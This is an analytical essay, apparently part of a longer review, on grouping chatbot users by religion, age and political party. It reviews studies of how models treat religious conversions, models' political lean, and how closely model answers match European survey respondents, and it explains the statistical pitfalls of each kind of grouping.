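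It is unclear on which topics the models neglect religion most. Wingate and colleagues conclude that models mention religion more often when asked abstract questions about death or truth than when asked about grief and marriage. Yet in their breakdown of the 150 questions, grief is among the themes with more religious content, and meaning and purpose among those with less.

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), by a related team, tested how 20 models respond to someone considering a change of religion. A simulated user told each model that they had belonged to one group all their life and now felt drawn to another. The 14 groups gave 182 possible conversions. GPT-5.4, one of the 20 models, rated every reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). On a sample of 28 replies, its ratings agreed closely with those of six human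 raters.

Every model supported some conversions more than their reverse. On average, models favored joining over leaving most strongly for Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and leaving over joining for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The religions involved accounted for about 30% of the variation in ratings, overall differences between models for 15%, and differences in how models treated particular religions for another 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored joining Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 favored leaving it, so it looked neutral on average.

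Unequal treatment of religions can be fair. When a Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude warned that former members report serious psychological harm from leaving. A model that encouraged every conversion equally would leave that warning out. Israelsen and colleagues take no position on whether models should support conversions, and they accept that some of the unequal treatment may reflect real differences between religions. That explanation is harder to apply to Buddhism, because models differ in whether they favor or disfavor it.

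Changing the language may not remove a model's preference for one religion. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) describes an earlier test in which models simulated debates between Christians, Hindus, Muslims and Jews. Christianity won disproportionately often whether the researchers wrote in Arabic, English or Russian.

Unlike these tests, *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses ESS data to measure how closely a model's own opinions match those of each religion's members. It finds that the gap between the best- and worst-matched countries is wider than the gap between groups on any personal trait, including that between Muslims and Protestants.

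### People hidden by a religious label

A broad label can combine groups that a model treats in opposite ways. Israelsen and colleagues found nearly unanimous support for becoming a Catholic and little for becoming a Jehovah's Witness. A single "Christian" category would have hidden this difference. They also treated Sunni and Shiite Muslims as separate groups, which Czymara and Eisentraut couldn't do because the ESS answer they used was "Islamic".

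Many people identify with a religion they don't practice. PRRI, an American polling organization, found in a survey taken after the COVID-19 pandemic began that 57% of Americans seldom or never attended religious services. Others worship outside the tradition they name. PsyPost's *New study uncovers an overlooked religious phenomena* reports that about a third of people in a mixed category that included "other faiths" did this, perhaps because they had no suitable congregation nearby.

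"Non-religious" is just as mixed. It can include a convinced atheist, an agnostic and someone who prays every night but belongs to no church. The atheist might resent a religious reply to a message about grief, while the person who prays might welcome it. In the American survey by Wingate and colleagues, 18% of participants chose "nothing in particular", the second-largest group, after Catholics.

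People of the same religion can also differ greatly between countries. *God and the Welfare State* cites research that found more individualistic themes in American churches and more communal ones in Korean churches. It also notes that Protestants in formerly communist countries seem to put less weight on self-expression and prosperity than Protestants elsewhere. The effect of being religious can also vary by country. PsyPost's *New study highlights the role of cultural variations* describes research in which religious people were more prejudiced than other people in only some countries. A developer who used American data to learn what religious users tend to think could therefore be wrong about religious users in Korea.

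Collecting better data on religion carries legal risks. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal religious beliefs unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice has held that this protection extends to information that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly. A developer who labels users as Muslim because they asked about fasting times in Ramadan may therefore need the same consent as one who asks users their religion directly. In countries that punish blasphemy or leaving Islam, a record that a user is an atheist could endanger that person.

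Wingate and colleagues suggest that a model could ask users whether they want guidance from a religious perspective. A grieving believer could then get the reply she wants without the developer assigning her to a group beforehand, although her answer would still leave some evidence of her faith in the conversation log.

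## Grouping people by age

Many services already ask for a date of birth, so a developer can sort users by age more easily than by religion. But everyone's age changes every year, and a difference between young and old people can have several causes. People may change as they grow older, for example when they have children or fall ill (an age effect). They may keep views they formed in their youth that people born later don't hold (a generation effect). Or an event such as a war, a pandemic or the arrival of ChatGPT may change people of all ages at once (a period effect).

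### Why a survey can't tell these effects apart

Suppose that a survey in 2025 asks people whether they want a chatbot to address them formally, and 30% of 30-year-olds, 40% of 50-year-olds and 50% of 70-year-olds say yes. Perhaps people come to like formality as they grow older. Or perhaps nobody changes, and each generation is simply less formal than the one before. Both explanations fit the 2025 survey perfectly, because all the 70-year-olds in it were born around 1955. They make different predictions for 2045:

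| Age | 2025 survey | 2045, if growing older is the cause | 2045, if generation is the cause | 2045, if growing older is the cause and formality also loses 10 points among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 50 | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 70 | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |

The last two columns are identical, so even a second survey might not settle the matter. Suppose a researcher fits this model:

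answer = a × age + b × birth year + c × survey year

A person's birth year plus their age always equals the survey year. If a model predicts answers using a slope for each of the three, adding any number to the slopes for age and birth year and subtracting it from the slope for survey year leaves every predicted answer unchanged, however many surveys there are. To separate the three effects, researchers therefore have to assume something they can't check with the data, such as that the survey year had no effect.

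A larger sample doesn't help separate the effects of age and generation. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025) compares the values of 80,814 people of different ages, but as PsyPost's *How your personal values change as you age* points out, some of the differences may be generational. *Religiosity Decline in Europe* combines nine rounds of the European Social Survey, from 2002 to 2019, which include people of the same age born in different years. It finds that later generations are less religious regardless of age, and links this to their greater openness to change. But comparing people of the same age in different years still doesn't separate the effect of generation from that of the period when they were surveyed.

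*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (2024) uses a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly. Among 10,860 adults aged 25 to 70, it finds few differences between generations from 2008 to 2019, but changes within individuals that continue into late adulthood. Those changes can't be generational, although the period could have caused some of them. The two studies' results conflict on how far values differ between generations. Data from one country over 11 years isn't enough to overturn the European result, but it is a good reason not to assume that values are fixed by the age of 25.

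### How soon preference data go stale

If people's preferences change as they grow older, a table of preferences by age stays correct, but the developer has to move users to new rows as they age. If the differences between age groups are generational, each user's record stays correct, but the table slowly goes out of date. An age band from 18 to 34 covers 17 birth years, so only about 6% of its members leave it each year.

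A period effect can be much faster, and it makes both the table and the individual records wrong. Desmet and Wacziarg (2018), in *The Cultural Divide*, report that the share of Americans who said homosexual relations were always wrong fell from 78% in 1987 to 39% in 2016. It fell by nearly 10 points between the 1991 and 1993 surveys. Too few adults die or come of age in two years for generational replacement to explain a drop of that size.

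*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether people's preferences about AI change over time. It followed up with 530 people who had described in 2023 how they wanted an AI system to behave. By 2025 the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, but 92% agreed that their old description still reflected their preferences. Nearly half edited it when given the chance, mostly in small ways. The only preference that became significantly more common was for personalized guidance, which rose from 42% to 50%.

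This suggests that statements of preference are still usable after two years. But people may tend to endorse their own words, and someone who still wants "honest, concise answers" might now choose differently between two actual replies. Two years is also too short to show much about how preferences change as people grow older or differ between generations.

### Eleven ways of dividing Americans

Desmet and Wacziarg mainly studied how much of Americans' disagreement lies between groups. They used 76 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), asked between 1972 and 2016, on subjects such as religion, free speech, sex, crime and public spending. They grouped respondents by each of eleven traits and calculated FST, the between-group share, for each grouping. They also used regressions to estimate how much each trait explains once the other ten are known (the last column).

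| Trait | Share in 1972–73 | Share in 2016 | Average share, 1972–2016 | Average added to the other ten traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 3.0% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Religion | 2.4% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Age | 2.5% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Family income | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Work status | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Region | 1.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Ethnicity | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
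| Political party | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Race | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Urban or rural | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Gender | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

In the early 1970s, age divided Americans more than any other trait except education. By 2016, the share of variation in people's answers explained by age had fallen by almost half, and six traits divided Americans more than age did, including party, where the divide had grown. If there were two age groups of equal size, on either side of 50% on a yes/no question, this would be like going from 58% of one group and 42% of the other answering yes to 56% and 44%.

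The age divide narrowed steadily on 32% of the questions and widened steadily on 11%, and most of the rest showed no clear trend. Growing agreement among Americans doesn't explain the overall decline, because the chance that two random respondents would give different answers barely changed, from 49.5% at the start to 49.1% at the end.

In Desmet and Wacziarg's model, a new attitude catches on in some groups before others, so a gap opens and may later close. They add on the blog ProMarket that divides have grown most where people can choose their group and avoid outsiders. Someone whose views change can switch parties but not age groups. The model doesn't show whether an age gap closed because older people changed their minds or because they died.

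These shares are also a poor guide to how stable preferences are. FST compares people surveyed at about the same time, so a period effect that moves everyone equally hardly affects it. For example, opinion on homosexuality could change greatly while the gap between young and old stayed small.

All eleven traits together explained an average of 13.5% of the variation in answers. A developer who knew a user's age, education, religion, income, party and the other six traits still could not account for most of the disagreement. Some of the remaining variation is random error in single answers, but probably not most of it.

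### Whether age works alike everywhere

*Age Differences in Personal Values* (Fung, Ho and colleagues, 2016) summarizes earlier research, which generally found that older people care more about communal values and less about agentic ones, such as personal success. If this pattern holds everywhere, a developer with users in many countries could make the same adjustment for age in all of them.

Vilar, Liu and Gouveia (2020), in *Age and Gender Differences*, studied 21,362 people in 20 countries. Older adults gave more weight than young adults to social values, including those concerned with norms. The researchers tested whether a country's wealth, gender gap or individualism altered this pattern, and found that culture barely changed the link between age and values. Miles and Yeh (2022), in *Do demographic predictors of personal values vary by context?*, found that the effects of demographic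 traits do vary by country. They were testing Schwartz's theory that people form their values through contact with social institutions, which differ between cultures.

Both findings could be right. Suppose there are two rich countries and two poor ones, and in each pair the gap between old and young is 30 points in one country and 10 in the other. The average gap is 20 points for both rich and poor countries, so wealth makes no difference, yet the gap is three times as large in some countries as in others. With only 20 countries, a test of three national characteristics could also easily miss a moderate effect. It is safer to estimate the age difference separately in each country with enough data.

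Comparing the age gap across countries can also help show what causes it. If people everywhere changed in the same way as they grew older, the gap should be similar in most countries, but if it depended more on when people were born, it should be larger where life changed quickly. For example, a 75-year-old South Korean grew up in a much poorer country than her grandchildren did, while the difference is smaller for a Swiss family.

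### How raters of different ages judge AI output

Age looks more important when people compare chatbots. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two unnamed models at once about a topic of their choice and pick the better one. Among 28 models, rank within an age group differed from overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

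Ranks exaggerate small differences, however. If 52% of young people prefer model A to model B and 48% of older people do, the two groups rank the models in opposite orders, though age accounts for only 0.16% of the variation in choices. The result from Petrova and colleagues is therefore compatible with the small shares in the GSS. Many of the lower-ranked models were also too close to separate statistically, but this can't easily explain why age mattered more than politics or ethnicity, since the researchers collected similar numbers of comparisons from each group.

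Older participants also declared more ties (12.5%, compared with 9.7% among the youngest). Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people may have different ideas of what AI is for. If the reason is instead that they have used chatbots less, the difference could shrink within a few years.

Age groups mostly agree when judging how persuasive models are. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), agreement between an age group's ranking and that of the whole sample (where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.98 for people aged 18 to 30, 0.93 for those aged 61 to 70, and 0.78 for those over 70. The older groups were also much smaller, which would lower their agreement even if age made no difference, because small groups give noisier rankings and have less influence on the overall ranking.

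Judgments of safety show a stronger age effect, though its direction is disputable. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analyzed ratings of 1,340 of these conversations by 252 people, grouped as Generation Z, Millennials, and Generation X or older. With other traits held constant, each step to an older generation went with an estimated 35% fewer "safe" ratings. But the caption to one of their charts describes the opposite pattern, with "unsafe" ratings decreasing with age. Race and gender had no clear effect on their own.

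In one conversation, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Among Generation Z raters, 55% rated the conversation unsafe, compared with 67% of the oldest group. The racial gap was far wider, at 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters. A trait with no clear effect across all conversations can therefore have a large effect in one.

The effect of age also varied by race, and was weaker among East Asian and Black raters than among White and South Asian raters. Race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection together explained 28% of the variation in ratings. Allowing the effects of the other factors to differ by race raised this to 30%. The raters' traits account for only part of the 28%, because the phase made the largest difference, and the last phase used a new set of conversations.

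A developer can also give a model an age label instead of asking people. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested how models weigh cultural expectations against personal preference when the people in a scenario are older or younger. The models wrote more about respect and propriety when the people were older and allowed more freedom when they were younger. The effect was small and matches the average difference in values. But the age groups Hanel and colleagues compared overlapped almost entirely, so the label would often be wrong about an individual.

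### People whom age bands hide

Children use chatbots for homework, games and company, but researchers seldom ask them what they want from chatbots. The main values surveys start at age 15 or 18. The youngest bands in the study by Petrova and colleagues and in the persuasion study also start at 18. A developer who wants to know what suits a 12-year-old has to extrapolate from adults. That is risky if the differences between age groups are generational, because no adult today grew up with chatbots from early childhood. A parent and child may also want different answers to the same question, and sorting people by age doesn't settle whose preference should count.

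Very old people are almost as hard to find. Only 58 of the 3,232 raters in the persuasion study were over 70, and those who take part in online studies are probably more comfortable with technology than others their age. Household surveys leave out residents of care homes. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive social media comments were. They aimed for at least 15% aged 50 or over in each region, but reached only 13% in Latin America and 10% in sub-Saharan Africa. Participants aged 50 or over also said slightly more often that they didn't understand a comment (5% of the time, compared with 4% for younger people), and the researchers removed those answers before their main analyses.

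A band such as "55 and over" combines people who are still working with people in their nineties. Age bands can also stand in for other traits. In Czymara and Eisentraut's study of Western Europe, the Muslims were much younger on average than the Christians, so a developer who compared younger and older users there would partly be comparing religions.

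## Grouping people by ideology or party

Political groups are unusual because people join them partly on the strength of their opinions, which are what a developer is trying to predict.

Surveys record people's politics in three ways. In self-placement, people put themselves on a scale, such as the ten-point left-right scale in the World Values Survey (WVS). Party choice is the party they identify with or would vote for. Issue positions are their answers to questions on topics such as abortion or health insurance, which researchers often combine into a score.

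A person's ideology and party can conflict. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, found that Americans with left-leaning views were less likely to call themselves liberals than to call themselves Democrats, though the difference has shrunk. In Germany, Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 survey respondents and asked it to recommend a party for each. Following the advice would have moved most respondents to a party closer to their own positions. The improvement was larger among people with little interest in politics or little formal education, so a developer who inferred opinions from party would probably misjudge these people most.

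### Why ideology predicts opinions partly by definition

A fair test of how well ideology predicts a survey answer has to leave that question out of the ideology score. Suppose a survey asks ten yes/no questions on which the public splits evenly, and the answer to one doesn't help predict the answer to any other. If a researcher counts each person's conservative answers and calls the total their ideology, the total will account for 10% of the variation in each answer, simply because that answer is one of the ten counted. The total would be useless for predicting the answer to an eleventh unrelated question.

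Grouping people by party is also circular, though less strictly, because people can choose a party that shares their views. Suppose two parties each have 100 supporters, and 50 in each oppose abortion. Party then accounts for none of the variance in views on abortion. If 20 opponents of abortion move from party A to party B, and 20 people who accept abortion move from B to A, opposition becomes 30% in A and 70% in B. Party now accounts for 16% of the variance, although nobody has changed their mind about abortion.

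In Desmet and Wacziarg's model, people who can choose their group would always rather join the side that shares their view than adopt the view of their current side, whereas real voters do some of both. In the University of Cambridge's *Political division in the US surged from 2008 onwards* (2026), Young suggests that people learn from political elites which opinions go together.

Ideology is defined partly by people's opinions, so it is less impressive when it predicts opinions better than country or age does. A developer who already knows that a user is conservative can still use that fact, but one who has to ask for a user's opinions to work out their ideology could use those opinions directly.

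### How American parties came to differ

This kind of sorting seems to have happened in the United States. In *Latent Polarization*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2025) find that the values of the two main parties' voters have grown steadily further apart since the 1990s, while the underlying divisions among Americans have been large and fairly stable for forty years.

*Endogenous Partitions* (2023), an earlier draft by the same researchers, reduces about 200 WVS questions to two dimensions, the combinations of questions along which people's answers vary most. Differences between party groups accounted for less than 5% of the variation along these dimensions before 2000, about 10% by the mid-2000s and about 15% in the last decade of the data. To measure the underlying divisions, the researchers used an algorithm to divide people into the two groups whose members were most alike. That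 split accounted for around 40% of the variation throughout.

In 1982 the average Democrat and the average Republican held almost the same position. By 2017 the average Republican was at the center of the larger, more religious of the algorithm's two groups, which contained about two-thirds of Americans. Democrats had moved toward the more secular group. The gap between the two groups' shares of Democrats grew from 5 percentage points in 1995 to 29 in 2017.

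Young and colleagues dispute this stability. They applied a similar algorithm to answers to 14 policy questions from the American National Election Studies between 1988 and 2024. The distance between the two groups' average positions rose 64%, from 0.22 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the spread of opinion within each group hardly changed. The gap widened from 2008 to 2020, mostly because the left-leaning group moved further left. They also found sorting. According to the University of Cambridge, 51% more people in the left-leaning group called themselves liberals in 2024 than in 1988, and 30% more in the right-leaning group called themselves Republicans.

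The choice of questions may explain some of the conflicting results. Five of the 14 policy questions concern inequality between Black and White Americans, while the WVS also covers topics such as trust in neighbors and the importance of family. The methods also differ. Desmet and colleagues recalculate the two main dimensions for each survey, so the split could still account for 40% of the variation along them even if both dimensions explained more of people's answers than before. The evidence that the parties have moved apart is therefore stronger than the evidence that the public has not.

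### Why party accounts for 1.4% in one study and 15% in another

Party's average share in the General Social Survey (GSS) was 1.4% between 1972 and 2016. The figure for the latest WVS wave is 14.7%.

The time period explains a little of this gap. In the GSS, party's share rose from 1.0% around 1990 to 1.9% around 2005 and 2.3% in 2016. Even with the 2016 figure alone, the gap is more than sixfold.

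Most of the rest comes from what the two studies measure. The GSS figure is an average over single questions, while the 14.7% is a share of the variation along two dimensions, which leave out most of what Americans disagree about. In the 2023 draft, the algorithm's best split of Americans into two groups accounts for 41.1% of the variation along two dimensions but only 8.3% along 75, which Desmet and colleagues consider basically equivalent to using all of them. The two main dimensions can therefore contain at most 8.3/41.1, or about 20%, of the total variation, because otherwise the split along them would already account for more than 8.3% of the total.

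If the parties differ only along the two main dimensions, party's share of all the variation is at most 20% of 14.7%, or about 3%. Differences along the remaining dimensions would add to this. With 3% as an estimate, the gap breaks down as follows:

| What is measured | Party's share | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| GSS, single questions, average for 1972–2016 | 1.4% | |
| GSS, single questions, 2016 | 2.3% | 1.6 times |
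| WVS, latest wave, all variation (estimate) | About 3% | 1.3 times |
| WVS, latest wave, two main dimensions | 14.7% | 4.9 times |

The two studies largely agree. The small difference between 2.3% and 3% could come from the choice of questions or from how each study defines party groups. The same conversion would turn the WVS figure of less than 5% before 2000 into less than 1%, close to the 1.0–1.3% in the GSS during the 1990s.

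For a reply to one prompt, the GSS figure is the better guide. If two equal-sized parties lean equally far in opposite directions, giving each its majority's answer suits about 58% of people when the share is 2.3% and 69% when it is 14.7%, but few single questions follow the main dimensions that closely. The questions that count most toward the first American dimension concern belief in hell, heaven and God, so the 14.7% is more relevant to how religious a chatbot should sound than to most other requests.

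Political labels do better when the questions are political. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a single dimension accounted for 32% of the variation in American voters' answers to 46 questions. The main dimension of Americans' WVS answers can account for at most about 12% of their variation, by the same reasoning as before.

### Which political groups language models match

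*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced OpinionQA, an early benchmark that set the pattern for comparing models' opinions with those of political and other groups. It uses questions from 15 Pew polls and the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* reports that models refined with human feedback leaned toward the views of liberal, better-educated and higher-income people. The developers of OpinionQA warned against treating a match with public opinion as a target, because even an exact match might not be desirable.

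Later tests found a similar lean. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* placed voters and models on one scale, on which strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every model scored below zero. *IssueBench* (2025) examined what models write when users ask for help writing about a political issue. It scored models' and voters' positions on each issue from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in favor). On average, the models' scores differed from Democrats' by about 0.3 and from Republicans' by about 0.8.

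The models match Democrats best, but they can still fail to represent many of them. Democrats were almost evenly divided on the death penalty (−0.04), while the models consistently opposed it (between −0.51 and −0.47). A Democrat who supports the death penalty therefore gets an answer that leans against her view.

Outside the United States, the party closest to a model can depend on how researchers measure closeness. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), 66 models answered the questionnaire that the Swiss website Smartvote uses to match voters with candidates. On a map based on the answers of members of parliament, the models sat left of center, nearest to the Green Liberals and the Centre party. But when the researchers compared answers question by question, agreement was highest with the Social Democrats and the Greens, which are further left. A model's country of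 origin made no significant difference.

A left-leaning model won't necessarily steer users to the left. In the German experiment, Gemini recommended the right-wing AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard formula did. The formula compares voters' positions with the parties' and gives more weight to the issues voters care about. Gemini almost never recommended Die Linke or the BSW, which both favor left-wing economic policies. The result covers only one model in one country, but it is a reason to test how a model treats users with different politics instead of relying on its answers to a questionnaire.

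### Whether supporters of different parties want different answers

Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, without telling them which model had written each answer. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that people rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

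People can notice a slant and prefer it, as a Democrat might with a left-leaning answer, so the researchers also tried telling the models to be neutral. The answers became more ambivalent, people saw them as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. The Polarization Research Lab says user satisfaction rose too.

In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a follow-up with models released by late summer 2025 and says that Democrats, Republicans and independents did not seem to want an AI that keeps them in an echo chamber. These results favor one balanced style of answer on contentious topics over a separate style for each party. Petrova and colleagues also found that political groups differed less than age groups in how they ranked chatbots.

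Still, people who say they want balance may choose answers that agree with them when they are upset or in a hurry. These experiments also don't show whether party matters for requests that aren't openly political, such as the message about grief.

### What a political label hides

"Left" and "right" separate people's values better in some countries than in others. The table below uses figures from Desmet and colleagues to show what share of the variation along each country's two main dimensions lies between party groups and between religious groups. The last column shows how far apart the algorithm's two groups placed themselves, on average, on the left–right scale from 1 to 10.

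| Country | Party | Religion | Left–right gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.7% | 13.4% | 2.14 |
| Germany | 13.6% | 25.2% | 0.65 |
| Ethiopia | 12.2% | 8.1% | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 11.0% | 18.0% | 0.10 |
| South Korea | 2.4% | 41.7% | 0.60 |
| Brazil | 1.4% | 14.8% | 0.46 |
| Average of 81 countries | 9.0% | 13.4% | 0.65 |

The American left–right gap is the largest of any country, so a developer who tested political labels only on Americans would overestimate how useful they are elsewhere. On average, religion accounts for more than party does, though this too is partly circular because many of the questions behind the dimensions are about religion. In Nigeria, party separates people's values almost as well as in Germany, but the left–right scale hardly separates them at all.

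The right-wing label can also apply to groups unfamiliar from American politics. The algorithm divided Ethiopians into four groups, and almost half the members of one had placed themselves at the extreme right of the scale. Two-thirds of that group were Oromo and nearly 60% were Muslim. A model that had learned what right-wing users want from American data would have little basis for predicting what these people want.

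Researchers who compare Democrats with Republicans often leave out the many people who have no party, which exaggerates how much party explains. Suppose 40% of people support each of two parties and 20% support neither, and that 70% of one party, 30% of the other and 50% of the unaffiliated say yes to a question. Party accounts for 16% of the disagreement if researchers leave out the unaffiliated, but 12.8% if they include them. Desmet and colleagues keep people who name no party as a separate group, though that group may combine people who ignore politics with those who dislike every party or won't tell an interviewer which one they support. Young and colleagues point out that in other countries it can be hard to identify two main political groups. Japan and South Africa have had one large party and many smaller ones, China has one ruling party and Saudi Arabia has none.

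A single line from left to right also assumes that economic and moral views go together. In the United States, they go together more than they used to. Young and colleagues found that in 1988, people with generally right-leaning opinions weren't necessarily more opposed to abortion than people with left-leaning ones. UC3Nomics' *Understanding Social Divisions in the United States*, a summary by Desmet and his coauthors, reports that in 1981 Americans could be split either by moral and religious values or by views on institutions and the economy. By 2017 the second split was no longer possible. Calling this second dimension "economic" needs some caution, because the questions that counted most toward it in 2017 were about trust, attending demonstrations and religious services, interest in politics, and prayer.

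In some countries, a single party can combine left-wing and right-wing positions. Germany's BSW, for example, combines left-wing economic policies with a restrictive position on immigration. A developer who knew only that a user voted for a left-wing party could misjudge her views on asylum even after correctly predicting her views on pensions.

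## Country compared with fifteen personal traits in Europe

Most of the figures so far come from different surveys of different people, so it is hard to rank country, religion and age against one another. *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, by Maria-Louisa Wightman, Guillaume Bied and Tijl De Bie of Ghent University, applies the same test to country and fifteen personal traits, using the same 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel who answered the eleventh round of the European Social Survey (ESS). The test measures how close their answers are to those of language models, not how much they disagree with each other.

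Seven of the traits describe people's economic position: education, income, how well they feel they manage on it, money troubles in childhood, occupation, main activity, and whether they live in a city or the countryside. The others are gender, generation, membership of the ethnic majority, immigration background, religious denomination, religiosity, interest in politics and time spent online. Language and ideology are not among the fifteen. Left–right position was included only as an opinion to compare with the models' answers, and it was dropped because at least one model always refused to answer.

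The researchers selected 47 questions, of which 21 are the short portraits that measure Schwartz's ten values and 26 ask for opinions on subjects such as trust, homosexuality, gender equality, climate change and European unification. They put every question to ten systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One Mistral model counts twice because they ran it at two levels of reasoning effort. They asked each question 20 times in English, without assigning the model a persona, and used the most frequent answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77% of the questions, while DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%.

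### Scoring one respondent

For one person and one question, the alignment score is:

score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / R

R is the length of the scale. Suppose a woman answers 4 when asked whether most people can be trusted, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the model answers 7. Her score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70. She is then asked whether gay couples should have the same right to adopt as straight couples, on a scale from 1 ("agree strongly") to 5 ("disagree strongly"). She answers 4 and the model answers 1, so her score is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. Her alignment score is the average over the two questions, 0.475.

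Wightman and colleagues define R as the range of the scale in an appendix, but as the number of possible answers in the main text. This section uses the range. With the number of answers, the woman's score would be 0.56. They say the score can fall to 0, which is possible only with the range. Using the number of answers would shrink the gaps between groups by about 10 to 20%, so the choice has little effect on which groups come out closest.

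The models' average scores ran from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. These averages are a poor way to rank models, because a model that always picks the middle of the scale is never more than half a scale away from anyone. The researchers therefore focus on how far each group's average score is above or below the average for all respondents. They calculate this difference for each model, then average it over the ten models.

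### Which groups the models are closest to

| People grouped by | Closest to the models | Furthest from the models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Sweden | Bulgaria | 0.0896 |
| Religious denomination | Protestants | Muslims, with Orthodox Christians also far away | 0.051 |
| How they feel about their household income | Most comfortable | Least comfortable | 0.0385 |
| Gender | Women | Men | 0.0095 |
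| Immigration background | Western | Non-Western | 0.0068 |

On a question scored from 0 to 10, Sweden and Bulgaria differ by about one point, and women and men differ by about a tenth of a point.

Country has the widest gap partly because there are thirty countries and only nine categories of denomination. With more groups, the highest and lowest averages tend to be further apart. If the averages for countries and denominations followed the same bell curve, the gap would still be about 1.4 times as wide for countries. The actual ratio is about 1.8, so the number of groups explains only part of the difference.

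People with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs were closer to the models, with a noticeable jump between a master's degree and a doctorate. Unemployed people were further away. Whether a model was closer to young or old people depended on the model. Averaged over the ten models, the youngest and oldest generations were both further away than those in between, but this came from combining models with different patterns.

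Religious people were further from the models than non-religious people. The researchers suggest that questions on gender equality and homosexuality may be responsible, because most models either refuse to answer them or answer in favor of equal rights. A few such questions could produce the whole gap. For example, Muslims scored 0.035 below the overall average, which could happen across 40 questions if they were 0.28 further from the models than average on five and no different on the other 35. In that case, a developer who treated 0.035 as a small mismatch on every question would underestimate the gap on the five questions and assume a gap on the 35 where there was none.

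### Whether countries differ because of who lives there

Many of Europe's Orthodox Christians live in countries such as Bulgaria, Greece and Serbia, and many of its Protestants live in the Nordic countries, so the gap between religions could come from differences between countries, or the reverse. Wightman and colleagues therefore calculated what each country's average would be if every country had the same mix of people.

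As an example with one trait, suppose countries A and B each have 100 respondents, and 60 respondents in A and 20 in B are graduates. Across both countries, 40% are graduates.

| | Graduates' average score | Other people's average score | Actual national average | National average with 40% graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Country B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

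Giving both countries the same mix of education levels reduces the gap from 0.10 to 0.06. Differences in education account for 0.04 of the original gap, and the other 0.06 is between people with the same education in different countries.

Inverse propensity weighting gets this result by giving more weight to people who are unusual for their country. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the probability that someone with their traits lives in their country. Of the 80 graduates, 60 live in A, so each graduate in A has a weight of 1/0.75, or 1.33. Of the 120 other people, 40 live in A, so each non-graduate in A has a weight of 3. A's 60 graduates then count as 80 people and its 40 non-graduates as 120, so graduates make up 40% of A's weighted total.

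Fifteen traits produce too many combinations to count in this way, so the researchers trained a program to estimate the probabilities. Its first guess at which of the thirty countries a respondent lived in was right 35% of the time. The mix of traits therefore differs considerably between European countries, and reweighting was meant to remove those differences.

Even so, the national averages hardly moved closer together. Their standard deviation fell by 1% (DeepSeek V4) to 15% (Mistral Large), and for six of the ten models the drop was too small to distinguish from zero. A Bulgarian and a Swede with the same recorded traits still tend to be at different distances from a model.

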